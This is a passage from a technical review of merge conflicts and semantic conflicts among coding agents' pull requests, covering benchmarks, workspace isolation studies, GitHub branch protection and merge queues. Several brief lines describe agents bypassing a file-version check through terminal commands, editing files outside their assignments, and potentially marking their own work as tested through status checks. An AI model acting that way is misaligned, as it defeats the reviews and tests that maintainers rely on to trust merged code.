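In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what to merge. On a busy project, someone has to choose from a queue of finished pull requests. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make that choice. It contains 581 pull requests written for copies of 18 real projects, about 32 for each. Some of the changes conflict, some depend on others, and some are safe only if the whole group is merged. Each project's public tests miss between 12 and 42 percent of these relationships.

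An agent sees up to 32 pull requests at a time and tries to merge as many as it safely can, in an order that works. The researchers tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, three times on each project. Only 8 of the 324 runs produced the best possible result. In 226 runs (70 percent), the agent merged at least one unsafe change or combination, and in another 59 it merged nothing.

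The study also tested a simple merge queue, a program that takes pull requests in order and merges each one if the combined code passes the public tests. It did not produce a safe result for the full set of pull requests in any of the 18 projects. On a more lenient score, which gives credit for each group of related changes, the best model reached 66.6 percent and the best of three simple queues reached 53.1 percent. Merging nothing scored 19.0 percent, because rejecting a bad change also earns credit.

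The agents identified only 35 to 58 percent of the important relationships, depending on the model, but they almost always respected those they had correctly written down. When the researchers told them the true relationships, their scores on the lenient measure rose to between 77.5 and 99.1 percent.

The researchers planted these relationships to make the test demanding, so 70 percent is not an estimate of how often real queues go wrong. But the result shows that a merge queue lets through whatever its tests don't cover.

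### Worktrees or a shared directory

All these tests took separate workspaces for granted. Two research groups asked whether agents need them, and got different answers.

Geng and Neubig compared CAID, their system of a manager and several engineers, with a version in which all the agents work in one directory. In the shared version, the manager assigns different files to different engineers and tells them not to interfere with each other. The researchers call this soft isolation.

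The experiments used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents get 16 Python libraries with the function bodies missing and have to write enough code to pass the libraries' tests. In PaperBench, they write the code for 20 published machine-learning papers, and a language model grades it against a list of requirements. CAID used four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored higher on both benchmarks using worktrees than using the shared directory.

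Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, ran the same benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found almost no difference between worktrees and a shared directory on Commit0-Lite. Their own system, STORM, did much better than either. It also puts everyone in one directory, but it keeps a version number for each file and a record of what each agent has read. When an agent tries to write, STORM applies this condition:

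```
for every file g that the agent has read:
    version of g when the agent read it  =  version of g now
```

If any of those files has changed, STORM rejects the write, even if the file the agent wants to edit has not changed. The agent gets the current text of that file and a list of the other outdated files, and can try again. STORM then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

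The idea comes from Kung and Robinson's optimistic method, and like that method, it would have kept one of the two permission checks.

The table shows the main scores in percent. Different models graded the two PaperBench columns, so their scores are comparable only within each column.

| Arrangement | CAID study: Commit0-Lite | CAID study: PaperBench | STORM study: Commit0-Lite, average of libraries | STORM study: Commit0-Lite, share of all tests | STORM study: PaperBench |
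|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 20.7 | 68.7 |
| Shared directory with instructions | 56.1 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 24.0 | Not tested |
| Worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 24.6 | 72.7 |
| STORM without comments | – | – | 70.9 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| STORM | – | – | 82.5 | 46.2 | 74.1 |

### Why the two studies differ

The CAID and STORM studies disagree less about worktrees than they appear to. The strongest evidence for worktrees is a 7.8-point gap on PaperBench in the CAID study, but the STORM study did not test a shared directory on that benchmark. The two studies overlap directly only on Commit0-Lite, where worktrees were 3.0 points ahead in one and 1.6 points behind in the other.

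Differences of that size could easily be chance. Geng and Neubig report two CAID runs on the minitorch library. One passed 8.7 percent of the tests and the other 34.3 percent, because the manager had assigned different files. That gap alone would move the average for 16 libraries by 1.6 points. Their significance tests compare CAID only with a single agent, not with the shared directory.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because its results differed between random seeds. In one set of runs, two ways of coordinating agents differed by 6 to 26 points (95 percent confidence interval). With a second random seed, no two arrangements differed by more than 3 points.

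Teamwork also had less room to improve results with the newer model. A single agent's score on Commit0-Lite rose from 53.1 percent with Sonnet 4.5 to 66.4 percent with Sonnet 4.6, while the score with worktrees rose by less than 5 points between the two studies.

The worktree system in the STORM study may also have been weaker than the original, CAID. On the library pyjwt, CAID passed 62.2 percent of the tests with the older model, but the STORM study's version passed only 5.8 percent with the newer one. If it had matched CAID's result there, its average across all 16 libraries would have been 67.3 percent, above the shared directory's. The worktree system's zero on one library with DeepSeek V4 Pro also looks like a failed run, because the study recorded no time or cost for it. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, worktrees and STORM have the same score, cost and time on the library jinja, which suggests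 a copying error.

The choice of score matters most for STORM's own results. Averaging the libraries weights each one equally, while the share of all tests passed gives more weight to libraries with thousands of tests, such as babel. STORM passed 20.2 percent of babel's tests with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 1.3 percent for worktrees. STORM passed the largest share of all tests with all three models, but its library average beat a single agent's only with Sonnet. The single agent led 75.3 to 70.5 with Qwen and 65.2 to 63.2 with DeepSeek.

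The paper's text says that worktrees performed "worst across the board", but its own PaperBench scores do not support this:

| Model | One agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 55.8 | 66.5 |

Worktrees beat the single agent with two of the three models. With Sonnet, STORM's lead over worktrees was only 1.4 points, and it depended on one paper where STORM scored 95.6 and worktrees 46.7. Worktrees averaged about a point higher on the other 19 papers.

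How closely the tasks depend on each other probably explains some of the difference between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues note that worktrees did well on papers whose parts fit neatly into separate files. On Commit0-Lite, STORM's lead over worktrees was 34.6 points for the most interdependent libraries, 5.4 for the middle group and 15.6 for the least interdependent. The lead did not shrink steadily as interdependence fell. The researchers also judged interdependence partly by how often the manager had rejected work during the runs, so a library could count as more interdependent simply because the agents did badly on it.

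The two studies also report different results for larger teams. CAID did worse on Commit0-Lite with eight engineers than with four. On the library simpy, its score fell from 92.1 to 44.3 percent after the manager assigned parts of the same file to different engineers. STORM's average rose from 71.3 percent with two engineers to 87.1 percent with up to eight. This supports the claim that early rejections are easier to handle than many conflicts at the end, though STORM's manager often used fewer engineers than allowed.

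### How much the read check contributed

Besides the version check, STORM requires that every time an agent edits code, it add a one-line comment with its name and the purpose of the edit. Other agents see these comments when they read the file.

Without the comments, STORM's average on Commit0-Lite fell from 82.5 to 70.9 percent, and its share of all tests fell from 46.2 to 26.6 percent. That left it 7.1 points ahead of worktrees on the first score and only 2.0 points ahead on the second. Most of its advantage disappeared even though it was still rejecting out-of-date writes.

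The researchers didn't test the comments in worktrees or in an ordinary shared directory, so the comments might help just as much without any version check. Or the two features may work best together, because an agent whose write has just failed can read the comments to find out why. The experiment supports STORM as a whole but gives much weaker evidence for the read check alone.

Other parts of the setup can matter as much as the choice of workspace. On eight of the Commit0-Lite libraries, Geng and Neubig found that the pass rate was 60.2 percent when the manager reviewed every round of work and 55.1 percent when engineers checked their own. That 5.1-point difference is larger than the 3.0-point difference between worktrees and a shared directory on the full set.

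### What a file-level check misses

STORM's condition covers files that an agent has read, but not files created later. Suppose agent A searches the shop's code for every function that changes prices and finds only `update_price`, in `prices.py`. Agent B then creates a file containing `bulk_update`. When A adds its cache to `prices.py`, every file it has read is still current, so STORM accepts the write. Customers will see old prices after the next bulk update. To prevent this, STORM would have to treat the search as a read and rerun it before accepting A's edit.

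STORM also checks one write at a time, while a database validates a whole transaction. An agent might write three files, then have STORM reject its fourth write because something it read has changed. The first three writes stay in place, and the agent has to work out whether they are still correct.

Agents can bypass the check by changing files with terminal commands, because STORM controls only its own file editor. STORM can detect such changes afterward but can't prevent them. It also doesn't coordinate commands that run at the same time, such as two programs reformatting the same files.

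In other cases the check is too strict. Two agents working on unrelated functions in the same file block each other, and a file that everyone has to edit becomes a bottleneck. Tracking individual lines would reduce these false alarms, but edits shift line numbers.

Agents' code may not work together even when every agent has read the latest version of every file. In the STORM runs that failed, most failing tests involved wrong results, missing functions, or code that did not match how other code called it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of these failures came from writes that had passed the version check. In nearly all the failed runs, agents also edited files outside their assignments, or several agents edited the same file.

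A shared directory lacks the stable view of the code that worktrees provide. STORM's engineers see one another's edits immediately, before the manager has reviewed or committed them. This can help agents adapt to each other's work, but an agent can also build on code that the manager later rejects. Its tests can also pass because of another agent's half-finished edit that is gone by the time the manager commits.

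## Merge conflicts among agents' pull requests on GitHub

Researchers chose the tasks in those experiments, whereas pull requests on GitHub come from ordinary work. Xiong and colleagues point out that pull request records show only the results of combinations of changes that maintainers tried. Researchers can check untried combinations for textual conflicts by having Git merge the old commits. Testing whether the merged code works is much harder because it requires rebuilding each project's old test environment.

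Three studies from 2026 count textual conflicts this way. All of them use the AIDev data set, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 1, 2025. A subset includes more detail on 33,596 of these, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

### Merging a pull request with its base branch

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, measured how often an agent's pull request conflicts with the branch it would merge into. They used only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, because developers resolve a pull request's conflicts before it is merged and Git keeps no record of them. They found 142,652 such pull requests and could run the merge for 107,026. Git reported a conflict in 29,609 of those, or 27.67 percent.

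Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in two files or fewer. The average across all of them was over 500 conflicting lines, so a few must have had very large conflicts.

The rate covers only unmerged pull requests, which are about 15 percent of AIDev. The rate for the whole data set would be about 4 percent if no merged pull request ever conflicted, and higher by an unknown amount if some did.

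A pull request with a merge conflict may have gone unmerged for another reason. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that developers gave merge conflicts as the reason for 1.1 percent of the agent pull requests they rejected, and gave no reason for 64.1 percent. An unwanted pull request can also develop conflicts while it stays open. Ogenrwot and Businge checked closed pull requests against the base branch as it stood at closing, but checked open ones against its state when they ran the analysis, at least five months after AIDev's cutoff.

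The rates differ by agent:

| Agent | Pull requests tested | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% |
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% |

Codex wrote 69 percent of the sample, and without it the overall rate would be 18.4 percent. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that teams should adapt their merging process to the agent they use. That seems premature because the comparison does not adjust for the size of the changes, the project, or how long each pull request had waited.

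Conflict rates rose with the size of the pull request, then leveled off. The researchers sorted the pull requests into ten groups by lines added and deleted. The conflict rate was 9.9 percent in the group with a median of 2 lines and nearly 30 percent in the group with a median of 25. It stayed at 32 to 33 percent for medians from 46 to 185 lines, then fell slightly for the largest changes. Splitting a 150-line change into three 50-line pieces might therefore leave each piece about as likely to conflict as the original.

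### Pull requests open at the same time

A conflict with the base branch may come from a person's edit, so these figures do not isolate agents working in parallel. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged agents' pull requests with each other instead. (They describe AgenticFlict as covering every agent pull request, but it leaves out the merged ones.)

Of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests studied, 79.4 percent were open at the same time as another in the same repository, and 40.2 percent of the repositories had at least one such overlap. These figures miss some work that is concurrent in the database sense, because an agent can start from old code and open its pull request just after another agent's has merged, so the two are never open together.

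Ten repositories accounted for 91.4 percent of the 580,913 overlapping pairs, so a random sample would have come mostly from those ten. To avoid this, the researchers took at most one same-agent pair and one different-agent pair from each repository. A same-agent pair is two pull requests from the same product, such as Codex. Pairs from different products made up 0.5 percent of the total and occurred in only 122 repositories.

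Pull requests conflicted in 119 of 601 pairs by the same agent (19.8 percent) and 48 of 115 pairs by different agents (41.7 percent). Xu and colleagues considered this a clear difference.

Three months later the same authors weakened that finding in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026). Repositories that use several agents might have more conflicts of every kind, so the paper compared one same-agent pair with one different-agent pair in each of the 60 repositories where both could be tested. The same-agent pair conflicted in 17 repositories and the different-agent pair in 26. In 15 repositories only the different-agent pair conflicted, and in 6 only the same-agent pair did. If both types were equally prone to conflict, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent of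 the time (p = 0.078).

The mix of products also explains part of the gap. Subramanian and colleagues calculated from each agent's own conflict rate that 37.4 percent of the different-agent pairs should conflict, not far below the 41.7 percent they observed. They no longer claim that combining products makes conflicts more likely.

Source code made up 84.4 percent of the 1,646 conflicted files. Files that list a project's dependencies, which are often expected to cause conflicts because so many changes touch them, made up 3.9 percent. But these shares count files, so a conflict that spans many files counts many times. Among conflicting pairs of pull requests, 19.2 percent had a conflict involving a dependency file.

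In 57.6 percent of Xu and colleagues' conflict reports, both agents had edited the same part of a file. In another 26.8 percent, one agent had edited a file that the other deleted, and in 15.1 percent both had created a file with the same name and different contents. Whoever resolves either of those last two types may have to decide whether the file should exist or which of two designs to keep.

The October paper also gives some evidence on how developers resolve such conflicts. It introduces MergeGym, a benchmark built from overlapping pull requests, which includes 5,936 pairs that developers had merged and that changed a source file in common. When the researchers merged each of these pairs again, Git reported a conflict in 21.1 percent. For 162 of the conflicts, they compared the disputed passages with the code the project ended up with. Of the 1,469 passages they could locate, 49.6 percent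 matched the later pull request's version exactly, 28.4 percent matched the earlier one's, and 12.8 percent contained both. Some passages fit more than one description, and 23.8 percent fit none.

Keeping one version is harmless if it already includes the other agent's change. Otherwise, it causes a lost update, as when Italy was dropped from the delivery list. The matching figures don't distinguish between these cases.

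### Conflicts without a shared file

The October paper's central result concerns 715 of the sampled pairs, 167 of which conflicted. In 79 of those conflicts (47.3 percent), the two pull requests changed none of the same files.

Two pull requests can conflict even when they have no changed files in common on GitHub. Git normally reports a textual conflict only when both sides have changed the same file, but a pull request's list of changed files and a merge of two pull requests start from different commits. According to GitHub's *Branches*, a pull request shows what has changed since the merge base of its own branch and the branch it targets. A merge of two pull requests starts from the common ancestor of their two branches, which may be older. Changes that one branch inherited from main between those two commits are part of the merge but don't appear in that pull request's diff.

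Suppose an online shop charges a delivery fee of 5. On Monday, agent A starts work and changes the fee to 7. On Tuesday, a colleague changes it to 6 and merges the change into main. On Wednesday, agent B starts from the new main and edits only the shop's emails.

```
                           shipping.yaml    emails.py
Monday's main              fee: 5           old text
A's latest commit          fee: 7           old text
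B's latest commit          fee: 6           new text

files in A's pull request:   shipping.yaml
files in B's pull request:   emails.py
```

The lists don't overlap. But the merge base of the two branches is Monday's commit, and the fee is different in all three versions, so Git reports a conflict in a file that B never edited.

In 64 of the 79 cases, every conflicted file appeared in exactly one of the two pull requests, as `shipping.yaml` does in the example. Subramanian and colleagues also tried to remove the inherited changes by applying each pull request's own edits to the common ancestor. B's branch would then have the old fee of 5, and the merge would be clean. They managed this for 48 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. The other 31 were inconclusive; in 19 of them, an edit did not fit the older code or changed a file that did not exist there yet.

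The paper presents this as a measurement of how often a known feature of Git matters. In the example, A's pull request conflicts with main whether or not B exists, because A's branch is out of date. The data set does not record what main contained at each moment, so it cannot show how many of the 79 are like this. Some of the conflicts may therefore have little to do with the second agent.

The conflict over the fee could also arise without an out-of-date branch. If the colleague had changed the fee on a separate release branch, and B had started from that branch and opened its pull request against it, both pull requests would merge cleanly into their target branches. The conflict would appear when someone merged the release branch into main.

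### Giving each agent its own files

Human and automated managers of agent teams often assign different files to different agents so that their work doesn't overlap. This prevents nearly all textual conflicts between the agents if they start from the same commit and edit only their assigned files. The 48 rebuilt pairs illustrate this. Geng and Neubig's system gives its engineers a common starting commit for each round of work.

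When agents start at different times, assigning them separate files is not enough to prevent merge conflicts. Someone else may change agent A's file after A starts but before agent B does. B's branch then includes that change, which may conflict with A's edits. A manager relying on assignments would also have to keep everyone else out of the assigned files, or have each agent update its branch before merging.

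Comparing lists of changed files afterward has the same weakness. A tool that checked only pairs of pull requests that share a file would find at most 88 of the 167 conflicts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was given only the repository's name and the two lists. It caught 92.0 percent of the conflicts with a shared file and 2 of the 79 without one. A simple rule that compared all the files changed on each branch since the common ancestor, including inherited changes, did far better, catching 94.9 percent of the conflicts in 497 pairs from repositories set aside for testing.

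An alternative to assigning files is to delay tasks that seem likely to overlap. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with the history of 97 repositories. Running pull requests one at a time prevented any two that changed the same file from being open together, but the work typically took 167.3 percent longer. Delaying only those that a model predicted would overlap typically removed 91.7 percent of the overlaps and lengthened the work by 65.0 percent. The simulation assumes that agents would have written the same changes in the same time after a delay. It also counts shared files rather than conflicts, and about four in five of the merged pairs that shared a source file had no conflict.

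Semantic conflicts can occur even when no two agents edit the same file. The two agents that removed the permission checks were working in different files. Agents can also duplicate each other's work. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6 percent had no changed file in common. If two agents write the same feature in different files, Git may merge both without a conflict.

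### Running the real merge

Git can check for textual conflicts directly, so there is little need to predict them. Both studies of pairs used the command `git merge-tree`, which, according to Git's manual, performs a merge without touching the working files or the index. In the October paper's records, the median merge took 0.02 seconds and 95 percent took half a second or less. The paper recommends checking every pair instead of predicting conflicts whenever the real merge is this fast.

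A hundred open pull requests make 4,950 pairs. One processor would check them all in under two minutes at the median speed, or in about 41 minutes at half a second each, excluding the time to download the branches. A script for this has to account for result codes that reverse when the command reads a list of merges. For a single merge, the command returns 0 if it was clean and 1 if it conflicted, but for a list it prints 1 for clean and 0 for conflicted.

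A clean result shows only that the text merges. Subramanian and colleagues propose four successive checks, in which passing one is never treated as evidence of passing the next. The examples in the last column come from earlier sections.

| Check | What can perform it | A problem it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Git's merge | Two agents give the same setting different values |
| Build | A compiler or code analyzer | Bill's new code omits the field that Abby added |
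| Tests | The project's test suite | Both permission checks are gone |
| Specification | A model checker or proof tool | Two fixes for one bug each add 1, and no test covers the result |

Predictions might be more useful for builds and tests, where a single check can take minutes or hours. The authors suggest using them to decide which pairs to check first, never to skip a check. In their test on text merges, a simple model ranked the pairs by risk, and checking the riskiest third found 81.2 percent of the conflicts. They did not go beyond text merges, so it is unclear whether the same signals would predict failed builds or tests.

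None of the three studies counted semantic conflicts. Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound on the total burden of uncoordinated work, which is reasonable because someone has to deal with every textual conflict. But the rates are not a lower bound on incompatible changes, because Git also reports conflicts between harmless edits, such as two new import lines at the same spot. About four in five pairs by the same agent merged cleanly, and any number of the pairs that merged cleanly may contain changes that do not work together. Xia and colleagues found one failure in 834 runs, but those runs were on changes that had already been reviewed, so the result does not show how common semantic conflicts are among these pairs.

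### An old sample dominated by one agent

The conflict rates for pairs also depend on how the researchers sampled them. Different-agent pairs were 16.1 percent of the pairs tested but 0.5 percent of those that existed, so the 47.3 percent figure is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole. The researchers took one pair of each type per repository, which gives a quiet project the same weight as one with tens of thousands of overlapping pairs. The 19.8 percent rate is therefore closer to the rate in a typical repository than to the rate across all overlapping pairs.

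Codex wrote 65 percent of the 33,596 pull requests, and Claude Code wrote only 459. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), however, Claude Code accounts for half of the commits attributed to agents between December 2025 and April 2026. The two sources are hard to compare because the first counts pull requests and the second counts only commits that its methods can trace to an agent. Those methods found just 843 Codex commits up to November 2025, so they must miss most of what Codex writes.

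AIDev also predates most of the growth in agents' work. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents were starting about 40 percent of all pull requests on GitHub by September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts that month's total at 110 million, about six times March's total and over a hundred times the number in all of AIDev. Doubling the number of pull requests open at once in a repository roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

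## What review, testing and approval assume, and how a merge broke it

On a busy project, nobody reviews all the shared code again after every merge. The team relies on a reviewer's earlier approval of the diff and an earlier test run on a server. Those checks may no longer be valid when the branch is merged, depending on what has changed since and how the merge combines the code.

### Six assumptions

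The table lists six things that people usually take for granted when they approve and merge an agent's work.

| Assumption | Isolation property it needs | What can supply it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewed diff is the change that lands | No lost updates, and no new writes after review | Dismissal of stale approvals; a merge from the correct base | Commits pushed after approval; a merge from the wrong base |
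| The tested state is the state that lands | Validation against the latest committed state | Strict status checks; a merge queue | Another merge after the tests ran |
| Nothing the approval relied on has changed | Validation of everything the agent and reviewer read | No GitHub rule does this fully; a second review of the updated branch helps | A merge that changes a file outside the diff |
| The diff shows every effect of the run | Writes stay private until commit | A workspace with no outside access or shared data | Emails, payments, edits to a hosted database or shared Git settings |
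| Discarding the workspace undoes the run | Atomicity: an aborted transaction leaves nothing behind | A disposable virtual machine with no outside access | Anything the agent changed outside the workspace |
| The history names the right author | Each commit holds one writer's work, under that writer's identity | Separate worktrees and accounts; signed commits help | A shared index or author setting; tools that add credits automatically |

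GitHub's rules cover the diff and the tests fairly well, but they cover less of what a reviewer relied on and do not cover effects outside the repository.

### What an approval covers

Administrators of a GitHub repository can set branch protection rules, which are conditions for changing a branch such as main. One rule requires a certain number of approving reviews, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. With this rule alone, a developer or agent can get approval and then push more commits. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could add dangerous code this way just before a merge.

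An optional setting closes the hole by dismissing stale approvals:

1. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the diff as it stands.
2. If the diff later changes, GitHub withdraws the approval. This can happen because someone pushes new commits, updates the branch from main, or merges a related pull request.
3. GitHub also withdraws the approval if the merge base moves and brings in new changes.
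4. The pull request cannot merge until someone approves it again.

GitHub announced the merge-base condition in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), along with fixes for two other weaknesses. Until then, someone could create a merge commit locally, include unreviewed edits, and push it to a protected branch, and GitHub would accept it as long as it had the right parent commits. Where these protections are on, GitHub now rejects a locally created merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have made. GitHub had also been adding up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so a change could be merged even if no single pull request had enough approvals.

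Teams that find repeated approvals tedious can instead keep earlier approvals valid and require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it.

All these rules compare diffs, which show only what the agent wrote, but an approval also depends on code the reviewer read elsewhere. In the example of the two permission checks, B's reviewer approved the change because `web.py` still had its check. Merging A's branch removes that check, but B's diff stays the same because it contains only `projects.py`. Unless someone updates B's branch, nothing triggers GitHub to withdraw the approval.

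By default, the rules do not apply to administrators or to anyone whose role allows them to bypass branch protections. In October, GitHub (2026) made generally available a new merging interface that lets automated programs merge pull requests, add them to a queue, or bypass the rules if their permissions allow.

### Testing on top of the latest main

Test results reach GitHub as status checks, and administrators can require certain checks to pass before a merge. Required checks can be loose or strict. With loose checks, the tests must have passed on the branch, however old its copy of main. With strict checks, which are the default, the branch must also contain the latest main. Suppose that pull requests A and B have both passed, and A merges first:

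1. B's branch no longer contains the latest main, so GitHub blocks it.
2. B's author merges main into B's branch.
3. The tests run again, now on the combined code.
4. If they pass and nobody else has merged in the meantime, B can land. If somebody has, B's author returns to the second step.

This resembles validation in an optimistic database, except that only the tests are rerun and the agent's work is kept. A pull request on a busy branch can need retesting many times, just as a long transaction can repeatedly fail validation. GitHub (2016) explained that strict checks catch incompatible changes that cause no merge conflict, but made the up-to-date requirement optional because the extra test runs burdened busy teams.

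A check can pass without a test running, because GitHub accepts "skipped" and "neutral" results as well as successful ones. Unless administrators require a check to come from a particular app, any person or program with write permission can also set its result, so an agent with write access could mark its own work as tested.

A merge queue gives the same protection as strict checks without making authors update their branches. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the steps:

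1. Someone adds pull request 1 to the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch with the latest main plus pull request 1, and the tests run on it.
2. Someone adds pull request 2. GitHub creates another temporary branch with main, pull request 1 and pull request 2, and the tests run on that one too, without waiting for the earlier run to finish.
3. If both runs pass, GitHub merges the second temporary branch into main, which brings in both pull requests.
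4. If the run for pull request 1 fails, GitHub removes it from the queue, rebuilds the other temporary branch without it, and tests again.

A user can also move a pull request to the front, which forces GitHub to rebuild and retest everything already in progress.

Administrators can slightly weaken the guarantee with a setting that lets a pull request that failed its own run merge as part of a group, provided the group's last run passes. This stops an unreliable test from holding up the queue. The final state has passed the tests, but main's history may contain an earlier state that failed them.

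### The cost of testing one change at a time

Testing every change on top of the previous one is slow. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan et al., 2019) gives the example of a project with 1,000 changes a day, each needing 30 minutes of tests. Run one after another, the tests take 500 hours, so the last change waits more than 20 days. This queue handles only 48 changes a day, so the backlog keeps growing.

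The paper comes from Uber, where thousands of changes a day went into a few very large repositories. Uber had good reason not to skip the tests. The paper examines concurrently pending changes to Uber's Android and iOS apps that affected the same parts of the code. With two such changes, there was a 5 percent chance that the later one would work alone but break main when combined with the other. With 16, the chance was 40 percent. These figures include textual conflicts as well as failed builds and tests, and they predate coding agents.

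A change based on a copy of the main branch that was one to ten hours old had a 10 to 20 percent chance of breaking the main branch. In one week before Uber introduced its own queue, the main branch of its iOS app passed all build steps only 52 percent of the time.

The simplest way to save time is to test changes in batches. The Chromium browser project collected changes every few hours and ran about four hours of tests on the whole batch. A single bad change made the batch fail, and people had to work out which change had caused it.

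GitHub's queue instead tests each pull request on the assumption that everything ahead of it will pass. This is fast when the assumption holds, but if an early change fails, all the runs that included it become useless.

Uber's SubmitQueue plans for failures as well as successes. If three changes are waiting, it might have to test seven combinations of them on top of the latest main, but it will use only three of the results. With n waiting changes, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible builds and the system uses n of the results, so for ten changes it would use ten results out of 1,023 possible builds.

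SubmitQueue estimates how likely each result is to matter and runs the likeliest builds in parallel. Suppose C1 and C2 each have a 90 percent chance of passing alone, and a 5 percent chance of conflicting with each other. The paper's formulas then give:

| Build | Its result matters if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| H + C1 | Always | 1 |
| H + C1 + C2 | C1 lands | 0.90 |
| H + C2 | C1 fails | 0.10 |
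| H + C1 + C2 + C3 | C1 and C2 both land | 0.90 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.765 |
| H + C1 + C3 | Only C1 lands | 0.135 |
| H + C2 + C3 | Only C2 lands | 0.09 |
| H + C3 | Neither lands | 0.01 |

Running H + C1, H + C1 + C2 and H + C1 + C2 + C3 at the same time therefore has a 76.5 percent chance of deciding all three changes in the time of one build. The real system predicts the probabilities from factors including the size of the change, the developer's record and the results of earlier builds. Its model was 97 percent accurate.

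SubmitQueue also determines which changes can land independently. Uber's build system divides the code into units called targets and records the dependencies between them. A change affects every target whose files it edits and every target that depends on those targets. If two changes affect no target in common, SubmitQueue can usually test and land them in parallel. It needs a more careful comparison when a change alters the dependencies, as 7.9 percent of the iOS changes did.

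SubmitQueue comes closer to checking a read set than anything in Git does. If `web.py` and `projects.py` were in separate targets, it would detect that the web code depends on the project code and test the two agents' changes together, even though the agents edited different files.

The researchers replayed nine months of iOS changes at up to 500 an hour and compared each method with an imaginary system whose predictions were always correct. At the highest rate, a typical change took 80 times as long as in that ideal system when a queue tested related changes one at a time, and almost nine times as long under the assumption that every earlier change would pass. With 500 machines, SubmitQueue took only about 1.2 times as long. The iOS code was an especially hard case because so many of its parts depended on each other, so the gaps would probably be smaller on most projects.

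This guessing uses a lot of computing power. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CI at Scale*, report that SubmitQueue was abandoning an estimated 40 to 65 percent of its builds before they finished. Small changes also had to wait behind large ones. Uber had already begun letting a small change go first if its build gave the same result with and without the large change ahead of it. This is safe because one of those builds has already tested the two changes together.

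The 2025 version predicts how long each build will take, prioritizes builds that could let a small change go first, and skips builds whose results are unlikely to matter. It reduced Uber's use of testing resources by about 53 percent and the 95th-percentile waiting time by 37 percent.

### Rules that no test covers

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues say that SubmitQueue guarantees serializability among changes. They define a change as a patch and the build steps it must pass. Serializability means the result is the same as if the system had applied the patches one by one and run the build steps after each.

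That is a weaker promise than running the agents one by one, which would have kept one of the two permission checks. A merge queue does not give agent B's task to an agent again. It applies the patch that B wrote from the old snapshot, then runs the tests. Whether anyone finds the missing permission checks depends on the tests and on the rules in force:

| GitHub setting | If a test covers the permission rule | If no test covers it |
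|---|---|---|
| Loose checks | Both changes land, and the next test run on main fails | Both changes land |
| Strict checks | B's author updates the branch and the test fails | Both changes land |
| Strict checks with dismissal of stale approvals | B's author updates the branch and the test fails | B needs a new approval after the update |
| Merge queue | The test fails on the temporary branch, and GitHub removes B | Both changes land with their original approvals |

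The combination in the third row gives the reviewer a second chance but little help, because B's diff after the update still shows only the lines removed from `projects.py`. The reviewer would have to open `web.py` again and notice that its check is gone. With a merge queue, nobody has to update B's branch, so switching from strict checks to a queue saves work but can also remove this second review.

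Each branch is correct on its own, so a reviewer who sees only one branch cannot see the problem. Finding it requires checking both changes together or checking the merged code, which a merge queue normally does by running tests.

Xiong and colleagues' merge queues scored poorly on deliberately difficult groups of related pull requests, where the public tests could not reveal at least one important relationship. The basic queue scored 5.4 percent. A queue that retried rejected changes after main had changed scored 2.9 percent, although it did better than the basic queue overall. The best AI model scored 32.4 percent on the same groups.

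A queue that considers one pull request at a time may also reject changes that are safe only when merged together.

### Effects and authors that a diff leaves out

Effects outside the repository, such as an email the agent sent, never appear in the diff. Tests on the merged code run too late to prevent these effects.

Some systems control an agent's actions during its run separately from what happens to its output. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents on GitHub's servers to automate project tasks. By default, the agent has read-only access, and separate jobs with their own limited permissions do the writing, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). This gives the agent's writes something like a commit step, where the system can still refuse them. The protection does not cover workflows that give the agent direct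 write permission, or custom jobs that a team adds.

Administrators can require signed commits, so that people and bots can push only commits with a verified cryptographic signature. The signature shows whose key signed the commit, but not who wrote the code. If an agent uses a developer's key, its commits carry the developer's signature.

Tools can record the wrong author without anyone intending to mislead. On April 16, 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding a co-author line for Copilot to commits. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that it did so even for developers who had turned off the editor's AI features. Anyone who uses such lines to identify agents' work will have counted some commits that no agent touched.

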